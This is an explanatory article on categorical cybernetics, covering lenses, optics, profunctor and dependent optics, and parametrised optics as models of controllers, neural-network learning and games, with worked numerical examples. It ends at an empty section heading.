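# Lenses, optics and categorical cybernetics as a theory of feedback and learning

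## Feedback systems and the mathematics used to describe them

Categorical cybernetics is a research programme that describes feedback systems using category theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how processes fit together. Its supporters treat controllers, machine-learning models and game players as variations on one kind of object. The main papers date from 2016 onwards, and many come from a group of computer scientists at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. The word "cybernetics" is older and refers to the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication in machines and animals.

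### Three systems with feedback

A simple example is a heating controller that sets a boiler's power in proportion to how far the room is below its target temperature, whereas a basic thermostat only switches the boiler on and off. The controller multiplies the temperature gap by a fixed number called the gain. If the target is 20 degrees, the room is at 17 and the gain is 0.5 kilowatts per degree, the boiler runs at 1.5 kilowatts. As the room warms, the controller takes new readings and recalculates the power. The room stays too cold if the gain is too low, but a gain that is too high can make the temperature swing up and down when the radiators respond slowly. An installer or a tuning program therefore adjusts the gain based on how the room's temperature has behaved.

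A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting them. A training program compares the network's output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number that measures how bad the error is. For each weight, it then calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. This rate is a derivative, and the list of all the rates is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process.

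The chain rule from calculus makes this practical because, when one function feeds into another, the derivative of the combination is the product of the two derivatives. Suppose a small network multiplies its input by a weight p, then multiplies the result by a weight q. With input 2, p = 1 and q = 3, the intermediate value is 2 and the output is 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 8, and it changes at a rate of −4 per unit of output. Multiplying by q gives −12, the rate per unit of the intermediate value. Multiplying that by the input gives −24, the rate for p. The rate for q is −4 × 2 = −8. Subtracting one hundredth of the gradient changes p to 1.24 and q to 3.08, and lowers the loss from 8 to about 2.8. The values are calculated forward through the network and the rates backward, and the backward calculation is called backpropagation. The update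 to p used only one number from the second stage, the rate of −12.

The third system is a player in a game. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player makes a move, receives a payoff, and can adjust their strategy. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0), so a player who cares only about payoff settles on defecting.

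| System | Goes forward | Comes back | Setting | What adjusts the setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heating controller | boiler power | the next temperature reading | gain | an installer or tuning program |
| Neural network | an output | rates of change of the loss | weights | gradient descent |
| Game player | a move | a payoff | strategy | the player's own reasoning |

The match is loose in places. A temperature is a measurement of the world, while a derivative describes what would happen if something changed slightly. The player in classical game theory does not improve a strategy in small steps either. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović et al., 2021) points out that game theorists usually assume a perfect optimiser who reasons about what each alternative would have brought. A common description has to allow for these differences.

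Capucci and colleagues observe that each process interacts in both directions with an environment and with a "controller" that supplies the setting. In the toy network, the −12 goes back to the neighbouring stage, which is part of the second stage's environment, and the −8 goes to the controller, which is whatever is adjusting q.

### Categories, diagrams and functors

A category consists of objects, arrows from one object to another, and a rule for composing arrows. When one arrow ends where another begins, the rule gives a single arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second. In the standard example, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions between them. In the heating controller, a function f subtracts the temperature reading from 20 to get a gap, and a function g multiplies the gap by 0.5 to get a power. Their composite, f ; g, takes a reading directly to a power.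 It takes 17 to 1.5, because f takes 17 to 3 and g takes 3 to 1.5.

Two laws complete the definition. Every object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow; for sets, it is the function that returns its input. Composition is also associative, so composing a chain of three functions gives the same result whether one starts by joining the first two or the last two. Arrows don't have to be functions between sets. *Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) gives another standard example, in which the objects are vector spaces and the arrows are linear maps. Unlike functions and linear maps, the arrows that matter most to categorical cybernetics carry information in both directions.

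Composition puts processes end to end. A monoidal category also has a way of placing them side by side, which mathematicians write ⊗. For sets, A ⊗ B can be the set of pairs with one member from A and one from B. Two rooms with a controller each then make a single function from pairs of readings to pairs of powers, and (17, 19) goes to (1.5, 0.5). One law connects the two ways of combining things:

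(f ; g) ⊗ (h ; k) = (f ⊗ h) ; (g ⊗ k)

On the left, each room has its own complete pipeline, and the two sit side by side. On the right, both rooms subtract and then both multiply. The law makes these the same process. The categories used here are usually *symmetric* monoidal, which means they also have arrows that swap the two members of a pair.

People rarely work with such equations directly and instead draw string diagrams, in which boxes represent arrows and wires represent objects. Joining wires composes the arrows, and stacking boxes combines them in parallel. Both sides of the equation above give the same diagram. According to Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, string diagrams are attractive because each one is both a graph and a piece of formal syntax, so one can calculate with it as with a formula.

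The diagrams can also show details that formulas leave out. Piedeleu and Zanasi consider the expression f(g(x), g(x), y), where g takes a long time to run. One diagram copies x and runs g twice, while another runs g once and copies the result. Both correspond to the same expression in ordinary algebra. If g is a plain function, the diagrams differ only in how much computation they require, but if g involves randomness, they can give different answers. Control engineers, who try to steer systems with inputs and outputs towards desired goals, already used drawings of this kind, called signal-flow diagrams. *Categories in Control* (Baez, 2015) describes Baez's work with Jason Erbele, which treats signal-flow diagrams as string diagrams in a symmetric monoidal category.

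A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and composition. For example, the list functor from sets to sets sends each set to the set of lists of its members, and each function to the function that applies it to every entry of a list. If a day's readings are 17, 18 and 19.5, subtracting each from 20 gives gaps of 3, 2 and 0.5, and halving the gaps gives powers of 1.5, 1 and 0.25. Preserving composition here means that converting the whole list to gaps and then to powers gives the same result as taking each reading through both steps on its own.

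### What compositionality promises

The reason for these definitions is compositionality. nLab's *compositionality*, an entry in a wiki for category theorists, defines this as the principle that the nature of a complex structure depends entirely on its simpler parts and how they fit together. The model example is a programming language in which each program stands for a function, and running one program after another stands for composing their functions. One can then work out what a long program does from what its pieces do. The assignment of meanings to programs is a functor. The hope is to describe each component of a feedback system once, draw the wiring, and compute the description of the whole in the same way.

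Compositionality is a strong demand, and familiar descriptions often fail it. Ghani and colleagues point out that the two players in the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate if they acted as a single agent, but defect as separate players. Cooperation can also become an equilibrium when the game is repeated, although it isn't one in a single round. So a list of each small game's equilibria is not enough to compute the equilibria of a bigger game built from them. Ghani and colleagues therefore introduced open games, which include more information about each part. An open game specifies which strategies would be best responses in every possible context. A context consists of what has happened so far and a function from moves to payoffs that represents everything still to come. Compositionality therefore requires working out what the description of each part must contain.

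### From cybernetics to categorical cybernetics

The original cybernetics grew out of a wartime attempt by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project did not succeed, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state and a desired one, as the heating controller does. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) generalised the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*: "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." Wiener's book *Cybernetics* followed in 1948, and the field flourished into the 1960s.

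The modern programme began with two separate problems. Ghani and colleagues wanted to build large economic models out of small games. Each of their open games has one function that runs forward from observations to moves and another that passes payoffs back. The computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons noticed that programming researchers already called such a pair a lens. A year later, Fong and colleagues asked when two learning algorithms can combine into one. They found that each needs a way to pass a message back to the one before it, and noted the resemblance to both lenses and open games. This convergence is fairly good evidence that the two-way structure comes from the problems rather than one group's taste in notation, though both groups approached their subject as category theorists.

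Jules Hedges, one of the game theorists, proposed the field and its name in a 2019 blog post. According to Matteo Capucci's *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023), Hedges moved to Glasgow the following year, just as Capucci arrived there to start a PhD. Bruno Gavranović was already in the group, working on a categorical treatment of machine learning. In 2021 the three of them and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel published the foundations paper, which put learners and games into one framework.

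Hedges later updated the 2019 post as *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* for the CyberCat Institute, a research organisation he co-founded. The updated post defines cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems", the intersection of control theory and systems theory. It also counts learning and strategic analysis as kinds of control, "with a certain amount of squinting". Hedges acknowledges that cybernetics went through a cycle of hype and over-claiming in the 1960s and 1970s and then collapsed, which gave the word a bad reputation among academics. He wants to reclaim it partly because it is "just too cool to not use".

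Older cyberneticians would have recognised half of that definition. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, called it the science of exceedingly complex systems. In a 2022 interview for The Santiago Boys, the historian Andy Pickering explains that Beer meant systems so complicated and changeable that nobody can calculate them. Hedges and his colleagues are trying to calculate, but their work is much narrower than the definition allows. They work on a small family of tools for processes in which some information appears to flow backwards. Backpropagation is the best-known example. The Bayes Centre's 2023 announcement of Hedges's talk *Introduction to categorical cybernetics* also lists Bayesian inference, payoffs in games, values in control theory and reinforcement learning, and updates to data and to state machines.

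This work makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is the mathematical claim that a single construction describes controllers, learners and players closely enough to be useful. The second is that we can learn something from this construction about goal-directed behaviour, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote about in 1943.

The mathematical claim could easily hold even if the claim about goals is false. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) uses lenses and parameters to build a framework that yields gradient descent and, when applied to particles joined by springs, discrete versions of the wave and heat equations. Nobody thinks the particles pursue goals, so sharing a mathematical form with a learner can't be enough to make something a pursuer of goals. Capucci and colleagues describe agents steering a system, but add in a footnote that agency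 is a property of the model, not of the system itself. For example, one diagram can show the heating controller as a process whose gain someone adjusts, while another shows it as an ordinary function of two numbers.

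## Lenses and optics

Database researchers encountered two-way processes long before anyone used them to describe games or learning. Most users of a database see only a view, which is a part of the database or something calculated from it. Reading a view is easy because the view is a function of the database. Editing one is harder because the system has to change the underlying database so that the view comes out as edited, and usually several different changes would do that. Bancilhon and Spyratos, in *Update Semantics of Relational Views* (1981), studied how to choose among them.

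### The view-update problem and the lens laws

Suppose the source is the pair (3, 4) and the view is its sum, 7. A user changes the view to 10. One rule keeps the second number and produces (6, 4). Another keeps the first and produces (3, 7). A third splits the increase equally and produces (4.5, 5.5). The view alone gives no reason to prefer any of these rules.

Bancilhon and Spyratos require a rule for translating view edits into database edits to be consistent and acceptable. A rule is consistent if the new database produces the edited view, and acceptable if an edit that leaves the view unchanged also leaves the database unchanged. In their example of a bad rule, a user who sees only the table of managers asks to replace a manager who isn't in it, so the view stays the same. The system then adds an employee to every department. The table of managers is still correct, but the rule isn't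 acceptable because the database has changed.

Bancilhon and Spyratos pick a complement, a second view that determines the whole database when combined with the first, and hold it fixed while the first is edited. Suppose the database is the pair (3, 4) and a user changes the sum from 7 to 10. The second number is a complement of the sum, because 7 and 4 together determine 3, and holding it fixed gives (6, 4). Holding the first number fixed gives (3, 7), and holding the difference fixed gives (4.5, 5.5). So the choice of complement determines the update rule. Bancilhon and Spyratos proved that every rule meeting their demands arises this way, if users can combine edits and can always cancel one. Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, replied that other reasonable rules exist if users don't need to be able to cancel every edit.

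The word "lens" comes from programming-language research. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues were building Harmony, a program that synchronized files such as the bookmarks of different web browsers. For each file format they needed a function *get*, which extracts a simplified view, and a function *put*, which takes the old source and an edited view and returns a new source. In *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations* (2007), they called the pair a lens. One example has an address book with phone numbers and web addresses as its source, and a view that contains only the phone numbers. When someone edits Pat's number, *put* needs the old source to recover Pat's web address.

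Foster and colleagues give three laws for a source s and views v and w:

GetPut: put(s, get(s)) = s

PutGet: get(put(s, v)) = v

PutPut: put(put(s, v), w) = put(s, w)

GetPut (acceptability) requires that putting back an unedited view leaves the source unchanged. PutGet (consistency) requires that reading the view after an edit returns the edited value. PutPut requires that a second edit completely overwrites the first.

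The rule that keeps the second number is put((a, b), v) = (v − b, b), and it obeys all three laws. Putting a + b back gives (a + b − b, b), which is (a, b). Reading the sum after an edit gives (v − b) + b, which is v. Changing the view of (3, 4) to 10 gives (6, 4), and then changing it to 12 gives (8, 4), the same result as changing it directly to 12. The rule that keeps the first number obeys the laws for the same reasons. A rule that always returns (v, 0) satisfies PutGet and PutPut but breaks GetPut, since putting 7 back into (3, 4) produces (7, 0).

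PutPut is the law people most often give up. Foster and colleagues describe a source with a version number that goes up by one whenever the text changes. Making two edits in a row raises the number by two, but making only the second raises it by one, so PutPut fails even though the lens is sensible. Researchers are still working out what the weaker combinations of laws mean. Wilson (2026), in *Categories of tagged lenses*, starts from lenses that obey all three laws and adds a record of past edits. The result still satisfies GetPut if the record ignores edits that change nothing, and PutPut if the record depends only on the first and last values of the view.

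Riley (2018) points out in *Categories of Optics* that, for sets, the three laws together force *get* to be a projection from a pair. Each source can then be rewritten as the view paired with the remaining information, which is Bancilhon and Spyratos's complement. For example, if *get* returns the sum of two numbers, (3, 4) can be rewritten as the sum, 7, paired with the second number, 4, which is the complement.

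### Lenses without laws

Categorical cybernetics keeps the two functions, drops the laws, and allows what comes back to be a different kind of thing from what went out. A lens from (X, X') to (Y, Y') consists of

a forward pass f : X → Y

a backward pass f' : X × Y' → X'

The prime marks the set of values passed backward, and f' need not be a derivative. The database lens is the special case where X' = X and Y' = Y.

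Consider a farm that has x crates of apples. It sends half to a wholesaler, stores the rest at £1 a crate, and later receives some revenue y'. Its forward pass is f(x) = x/2 and its backward pass, the profit, is f'(x, y') = y' − x/2. The wholesaler packs five crates to a pallet, so g(y) = y/5. A buyer responds with a price per pallet z', and the wholesaler passes the takings back to the farm, so g'(y, z') = z' × y/5. Joining the two lenses gives

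forward: g(f(x))

backward: f'(x, g'(f(x), z'))

With 20 crates, the farm sends 10 and the wholesaler makes 2 pallets. If the buyer pays £30 a pallet, £60 goes back to the farm, which subtracts £10 for storage and ends up with £50. The backward formula looks awkward because g' depends on what the wholesaler received, f(x), and f' depends on what the farm started with, x. The same rule joins longer chains, and the bracketing doesn't affect the result. The identity lens passes everything along unchanged in both directions. Lenses are therefore the arrows of a category whose objects are pairs of sets.

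The lens laws make no sense for the farm. The backward pass returns £50 rather than a revised pile of apples, so there is nothing to run forward again. Learning and control work the same way. In the toy network, the −12 sent back to the first stage was a rate of change, not a new input to the second stage. In an open game, the player gets back a payoff, not a new observation. A controller may get back an estimate of how good the resulting state is. In each case the backward pass returns feedback about the source, which some other process may use to change the source.

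The lens laws required the two passes to be consistent with each other. Without them, any function with the right inputs and outputs counts as a backward pass, including one that ignores the response and always returns zero. Calling a system a lens therefore describes how information travels through it but doesn't guarantee accurate or useful feedback, which depends on the choice of backward pass.

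### Optics and residuals

The farm's backward pass takes the original 20 crates as an input, but it only needs to know that 10 went into storage. Optics make this stored information explicit. An optic from (X, X') to (Y, Y') consists of an object M, called the residual, and two arrows:

f : X → M ⊗ Y

f' : M ⊗ Y' → X'

The forward pass sends out Y and keeps M, and the backward pass combines M with the response. For the farm, the forward pass maps 20 to (10 stored, 10 sent), and the backward pass maps (10 stored, £60) to £50. The residual M is similar to the database complement but less constrained. It holds whatever the backward pass will need, but M and Y together need not determine X.

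The farm could also write down "20" and halve it when the storage bill arrives. This is a different triple of residual, forward pass and backward pass, but it behaves identically from outside, so the definition treats the two as the same optic. In general, given an arrow u from M to N, one can apply u at the end of the forward pass and store the result, or store M and apply u at the start of the backward pass. In the farm's case, u halves a number. Mathematicians say that u slides between the passes, and triples that differ only by sliding are equal as optics. Riley describes the residual as "scratch space" that nobody outside can inspect, and notes that an optic generally has no single correct choice of M.

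Papers usually compress this definition into one formula:

Optic((X, X'), (Y, Y')) = ∫^M C(X, M ⊗ Y) × C(M ⊗ Y', X')

Here C(A, B) means the set of arrows from A to B in the category C. The integral sign with a raised M denotes a coend, not an integral from calculus. For each possible residual M, the formula pairs every forward pass with every backward pass. It then collects the pairs for all M and merges any two that a series of slides connects. Each merged group is one optic.

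Optics are easier to compose than lenses. The composite runs both forward passes, keeps both residuals, and then runs the backward passes in reverse order. For the farm and the wholesaler, it stores "10 crates kept" and "2 pallets made", so nothing has to be calculated twice. In a string diagram, an optic is a process with a hole in the middle and the residual wire running past it. Composing two optics means putting one inside the hole of the other.

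### When optics are just lenses

If the arrows are ordinary functions and ⊗ forms pairs, optics and lenses are the same. Riley derives this in two steps. First, a function from X to M × Y is the same as two functions, m from X to M and f₀ from X to Y. Second, m can be moved into the backward pass. The forward pass then copies x, keeps one copy as the residual and applies f₀ to the other. The backward pass takes x and y' and computes f'(m(x), y'), where f' is the original backward pass. Every optic is therefore equivalent to one whose residual is X, which is a lens with f₀ as its forward pass.

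Equivalent lenses and optics can require different amounts of time and memory to run. The rule for composing lenses uses f(x) in the backward pass, so a program that follows it literally calculates f(x) again. In a chain of 100 lenses built by adding one at a time to the end, the backward pass evaluates forward functions 4,950 times. Bracketing the same chain the other way reduces this to 99. An optic avoids the repetition by storing each stage's residual in memory. Bruno Gavranović's *Optics vs Lenses, Operationally* (2022) stresses that lenses are simpler to write down but more complicated to compose. His *Space-time tradeoffs of lenses and optics via higher category theory* (2022) makes the comparison precise. Converting a lens to an optic and back returns exactly the same lens, but converting an optic to a lens and back replaces its residual with the whole input, so the backward pass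 has to recompute what the original optic had stored.

With randomness, lenses and optics differ in more than efficiency. Suppose the farm tosses a coin to decide whether to send 5 of its 20 crates or 15. The possible outcomes are "15 kept, 5 sent" and "5 kept, 15 sent". The first step of the derivation requires splitting this into two separate random functions, one for the crates kept and one for the crates sent. Together, these could produce "15 kept, 15 sent", which is impossible. A lens's backward pass receives only the number 20 and the revenue, so in general it cannot recover which outcome occurred. Tossing the coin again would give the wrong storage bill half the time. The optic stores the number of crates kept. Piedeleu and Zanasi's two diagrams differed for the same reason.

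Game theory has to cover this case because players often need to randomise. Riley wrote in 2018 that the right replacement for lenses in probabilistic games was not yet clear. Rischel's Strathclyde doctoral thesis, *Markov Fibrations* (2025), treats optics as the standard replacement and calls the extension to random processes "absolutely essential" for game theory.

Copying also fails for quantum processes, and there is now a good argument that optics are the natural choice for such settings. *Monoidal su-categories* (Wilson and Chiribella, 2026) lists properties that any theory of processes with one hole should have. The main one is that filling the hole should still work when the inserted process is only part of a larger joint process. The paper proves that optics are the minimal theory with these properties, meaning that they translate into any other such theory in an essentially unique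 way. Superchannels, the version quantum physicists use, are one such theory.

### The profunctor form

Programmers use optics to read and edit nested data, such as getting from a customer to an address and from the address to a street. They want to combine these accessors freely, but this is clumsy when each one is written as a pair of functions. *Profunctor Optics* (Pickering, Gibbons and Wu, 2017) describes another form in which each accessor is a single function.

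An optic can be described by what it does to whatever fills its hole. A profunctor P assigns to each pair (A, A') a set P(A, A'), whose members can be thought of as processes that take in an A and give out an A'. One can attach ordinary functions before and after such a process. In the simplest example, P(A, A') is the set of all functions from A to A'. In others, the processes might fail or produce a random result. Optics need profunctors that can also turn a process from A to A' into a process from M ⊗ A to M ⊗ A' that leaves M unchanged. Such a profunctor is called a Tambara module.

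Take an optic with passes f and f', and a process from Y to Y'. Carry M along beside the process, attach f before it and f' after it, and the result is a process from X to X'. At the farm, the process filling the hole might be a market that pays £6 a crate. Twenty crates become 10 stored and 10 sent, then 10 stored and £60, then £50. The optic has converted a rule from crates sent to revenue into a rule from crates harvested to profit. The profunctor form is this conversion, carried out in the same way for every Tambara module P:

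P(Y, Y') → P(X, X')

The residual no longer appears in the type. A second optic, from (Y, Y') to (Z, Z'), becomes a function from P(Z, Z') to P(Y, Y'). Combining the two optics means applying the second function and then the first. This is ordinary function composition, which most programming languages already have.

Clarke, Elkins and colleagues (2020), in *Profunctor optics, a categorical update*, give the example of the text "221b Baker St, London, UK". A prism, which is an optic for data that may or may not have a certain form, tries to read the text as an address, and a lens picks out the street. Joining the two with the usual composition dot of the programming language Haskell gives an accessor that can replace the street with "4 Marylebone Rd" inside the original text. Prisms come from the same definition as lenses, with "either M or Y" in place of "both M and Y".

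By the equivalence theorem, these uniform conversions correspond one-to-one with optics. The construction above turns an optic into a conversion. To recover the optic, note that the conversion works for every P, including the one where P(A, A') is the set of optics from (A, A') to (Y, Y'). Applied to the identity optic on (Y, Y'), the conversion returns the original optic from (X, X') to (Y, Y'). Pickering and colleagues proved the equivalence for the accessors programmers already used, and Riley gives it for optics in general. The profunctor form moves the bookkeeping into the functions, so programmers don't have to see it.

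### Mixed optics and dependent lenses

Sometimes the two passes belong to different categories. The forward pass might be an ordinary function while the backward pass is random or writes to a log. A mixed optic takes its forward arrows from a category C and its backward arrows from a category D. The residual comes from a third category, whose objects can be combined with those of C and D. Riley sketched the definition as future work, and Clarke and colleagues developed it and extended the profunctor theorem to cover it. One of their examples is a box that has no side effects when read but logs every change to its contents. *On Graded Monads, Distributive Laws and Costrong Functors* (2025) points out that the two sides of a mixed optic interact only through the residual, and suggests that an even looser definition would work.

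Dependent lenses relax a different restriction, that the set Y' of possible responses is the same for every output of the forward pass. A dependent lens gives each output y its own set of responses Y'(y). For example, a seller might either ask a buyer to name a price, which calls for a number, or make a fixed offer, which calls for a yes or no. The forward pass is still a function f from X to Y. For each x, the backward pass is a function from Y'(f(x)) to X'(x), so it only has to handle responses that make sense for what was sent.

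These lenses have a neat description in terms of polynomials. Suppose one output has three possible responses and another has two. For any set S, write

p(S) = S³ + S²

A member of p(S) is a choice of output together with a plan that assigns a member of S to each possible response. The exponents count the responses, and the plus sign means "either". A functor of this form is called a polynomial functor. A dependent lens converts plans of one kind into plans of another. Given an x and a plan for the responses in X'(x), it sends x forward to f(x), then passes each response there back to X'(x) and follows the original plan. Braithwaite, Capucci and colleagues (2021), in *Fibre optics*, note that dependent lenses are equivalent to the natural transformations between polynomial functors, which are the conversions that work the same way for every S.

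### The search for dependent optics

Optics handle randomness and dependent lenses handle responses that vary with the output, but neither handles both. Braithwaite and colleagues observed that this had split applied category theorists into two groups, each using one of the generalisations.

Games need both random moves and sets of possible payoffs that depend on earlier choices. Rischel considers a player who chooses between two branches, each with its own later moves and payoffs. Ordinary lenses have no suitable way to join the branches, since the payoffs that can come back depend on the branch. Dependent lenses do, but they leave out random moves. Adding random moves is difficult because a dependent lens needs the set Y'(f(x)) for the response to come from. If f is random, x doesn't determine f(x), so there is no single such set.

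There have been several attempts to define a common generalization of optics and dependent lenses. Vertechi's *Dependent Optics* (2022) gives a definition that includes mixed optics and one general form of dependent lens as special cases. Milewski's *Compound Optics* (2022) offers another, but reports that it's unclear how to extend the profunctor form to it. Rischel finds the existing attempts "generally very ad hoc" and objects that Vertechi's definition encodes simple lenses in two different ways. He also objects that the version meant for probabilistic processes doesn't contain the ordinary probabilistic optics, which makes it unsuitable for games.

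Rischel's own solution covers Markov categories, which are designed for random processes. It describes how random maps between outputs relate to random maps between the sets attached to them, instead of trying to pick out a single set of responses for a random output. The construction includes both optics and dependent lenses in this setting. It also yields the category of open games that the game theorists wanted, with random moves and a general operation for branching.

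A more general solution may exist, but it had not been published as a paper when Hedges described it in the CyberCat Institute's *Dependent optics II* (2025). Hedges, Rischel and three colleagues worked on the problem for two years and announced many false solutions. Hedges says that they then solved it but ran out of the time and energy to write it up. The post rebuilds ordinary and mixed optics by a method meant to generalise. It starts with forward and backward passes that share no information, then adds arrows that let the forward wire turn back. It leaves the dependent case for later posts, and Hedges says that how this relates to Vertechi's construction still has to be worked out. Rischel's thesis gives a usable answer for probability, but the broader claim still rests mostly on talks and blog posts.

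## Parameters and controllers

Lenses and optics have no settings that can be changed from outside. The farm, for example, always sends half its crates to the wholesaler. A network has weights that a training program adjusts, and a player has a strategy to choose, so a description of either needs a separate input for the weights or the strategy. The Para construction provides this input by turning a category into a new one with the same objects, in which every arrow has an extra input called the parameter.

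### The Para construction

In the new category, an arrow from X to Y consists of an object P, which is the type of the parameter, and an arrow of the old category

f : P ⊗ X → Y

The first stage of the toy network multiplies its input by a weight, so P, X and Y are all the set of real numbers and f(p, x) = px. P is part of the arrow's definition, so two arrows from X to Y can have different kinds of parameter.

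Suppose a second arrow from Y to Z has parameter Q and function g : Q ⊗ Y → Z. The composite has parameter Q ⊗ P and takes

((q, p), x) to g(q, f(p, x))

The first stage's output becomes the second stage's input, and both parameters remain to be set. For the two layers of the toy network, the composite takes ((q, p), x) to qpx. With p = 1, q = 3 and input 2, the output is 6, as before. A third layer would add a third weight, and each weight's position in the nested pairs would show which layer it belongs to.

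Both p and x are simply inputs to the function f. Capucci and Myers (2024), in *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*, explain that p and x differ in how their values are set. Gradient descent sets the weights, while a user of the finished model supplies the input. They trace this way of composing to a 2012 paper by Hermida and Tennent, and say that applied category theorists noticed it only after Fong and colleagues used it to describe learning.

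The new category contains the original one as the arrows with a trivial parameter (*Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, 2024). For sets, a trivial parameter is one with only one possible value.

Para isn't quite a category, because its composition is not exactly associative. With three layers, one bracketing collects the weights as ((r, q), p) and the other as (r, (q, p)). These contain the same numbers but are different nested pairs. The usual remedy is to add arrows between arrows and require only that a reversible one connects the two composites, which gives a bicategory. In Para, the arrows between arrows are changes of parameter.

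### Reparametrisation

Given a parametrised arrow f with parameter P, and any function r from a new parameter object P' to P, one can build a new arrow

f'(p', x) = f(r(p'), x)

This is reparametrisation. For example, the installer of the heating controller might set the gain with a dial marked from 0 to 10 instead of typing it in. If r divides the dial position by 10, setting the dial to 5 gives the gain of 0.5 used earlier. The controller itself hasn't changed, but the installer can no longer choose a gain above 1.

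Weight tying, in which several parts of a network share a weight, is another case. The function r copies one number w to (w, w). Tying the two layers of the toy network this way gives a network that takes x to w²x. The tied network cannot multiply its input by a negative number, although the original could multiply it by any real number.

### Parametrised optics

Capucci, Gavranović, Hedges and Rischel apply Para to optics in their 2021 foundations paper. An optic's backward pass, M ⊗ Y' → X', already has the form of a parametrised arrow, with the residual M as its parameter. The forward pass, X → M ⊗ Y, has the residual on the output side instead. Unlike a parameter, which is visible from outside, the residual stays inside the optic. Two optics are equal by definition if they differ only by sliding a function along the residual, whereas two parametrised arrows that differ by a reparametrisation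 remain different.

A parametrised optic from (X, X') to (Y, Y') has a pair of parameter objects, (P, P'), and two passes:

v : P ⊗ X → M ⊗ Y

u : M ⊗ Y' → P' ⊗ X'

A parametrised optic has six external wires, two at each of three ports. X enters and X' leaves on the left, while Y leaves and Y' enters on the right. P enters and P' leaves at the parameter port, which is usually drawn at the top or bottom.

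In one round of the toy network, the second layer receives the value 2 from the left and the weight 3 at its parameter port. The forward pass sends their product, 6, out to the right and keeps both numbers as the residual. The environment on the right returns the rate of change of the loss, −4. The backward pass multiplies this by the stored weight to send −12 to the left, and by the stored value to send −8 out of the parameter port. The first layer receives the −12 from the right and multiplies it by its stored input, 2, to send −24 out of its own parameter port. Together, the two layers form one parametrised optic that takes in the weights (3, 1) and returns (−8, −24).

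In slides for a 2021 talk, Capucci and colleagues label the ports for four kinds of system. Three of these are supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers; variational inference, which approximates a probability calculation by optimising a simpler one; and reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses rewards to learn a policy, its rule for choosing actions.

| System | Setting | Feedback on the setting | Response from the right | Feedback sent left |
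| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised learning | weights | gradient for the weights | gradient for the output | gradient for the input |
| Game | strategies | individual payoffs | payoffs for the output | payoffs for the input |
| Variational inference | model parameters | errors | the observed output | revised belief about the input |
| Reinforcement learning | policy | value of the policy | value of the output | value of the input |

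The slides' central claim is that parametrised optics are "the right setting" for cybernetic processes. Labelling the wires supports this claim only a little, because someone must still define the two passes for each system and check that they reproduce the known method. The foundations paper does this for neural networks and games.

### Weight tying on the way back

With optics, reparametrisation has to handle feedback as well as settings, so whatever is attached to the parameter port is itself an optic. Its forward pass carries the setting and its backward pass the feedback. Gradient descent can also be attached this way.

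Suppose two components each multiply an input by the same weight, 2. The inputs are 1 and 3, so the outputs are 2 and 6, while the correct outputs are 4 and 7. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the responses from the right are −2 and −1. Each component multiplies its response by its input and sends back the result as feedback on the weight, −2 from the first and −3 from the second. The components have separate parameter ports but share one weight, so the copying optic adds the two pieces of feedback and returns −5.

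Adding is correct because changing the shared weight changes both copies. Raising it from 2 to 2.01 lowers the loss from 2.5 to about 2.45, a change of about −5 × 0.01.

Capucci and colleagues use this to describe a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates samples and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real data. The discriminator appears twice in their diagram, applied once to a generated sample and once to a real one. The two appearances represent a single network because its weights are copied to both places and the gradients from both are added on the backward pass.

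The addition comes from calculus, not from Para. Capucci and colleagues derive the copying optic from the copy function, using the same procedure that gives every layer its backward pass. When the feedback isn't a derivative, the modeller has to decide how to combine two pieces of it, and adding them may not be right.

### The arena and the agents

Capucci and colleagues use the horizontal wires in their diagrams for the system that agents act in, and call this system an arena or a protocol. The vertical wires belong to the agents, who supply settings and receive feedback about those settings.

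The heating controller can have two such agents. If its target and gain are both parameters, the resident can set the target and the installer can set the gain. Composing the controller's two steps gives one process with both settings at its parameter port. A fuller model would also send each person different feedback, perhaps a comfort level for the resident and a record of temperature swings for the installer.

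Reparametrisation describes what happens on the agents' side without changing the arena. For example, tying two parameters together makes two components "the same player". Capucci and colleagues also reinterpret the residual as the agents' private state, a memory that makes the feedback depend on what the agents did. In the round traced above, the second layer could compute its −12 only because it had stored the weight it used.

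Agency is a property of the model, so one could just as validly treat the resident's target as an ordinary input, like the temperature reading, and the installer as the only agent.

A parametrised optic also doesn't close the feedback loop. The −8 leaves through the parameter port, but nothing in the optic uses it to update the weight to 3.08. Capucci and colleagues point out that the structure lacks a feedback mechanism, which they call central to cybernetics. They add one separately for each of their examples, using gradient descent for networks and, for games, selection relations, which specify the choices an agent accepts.

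### Actegories

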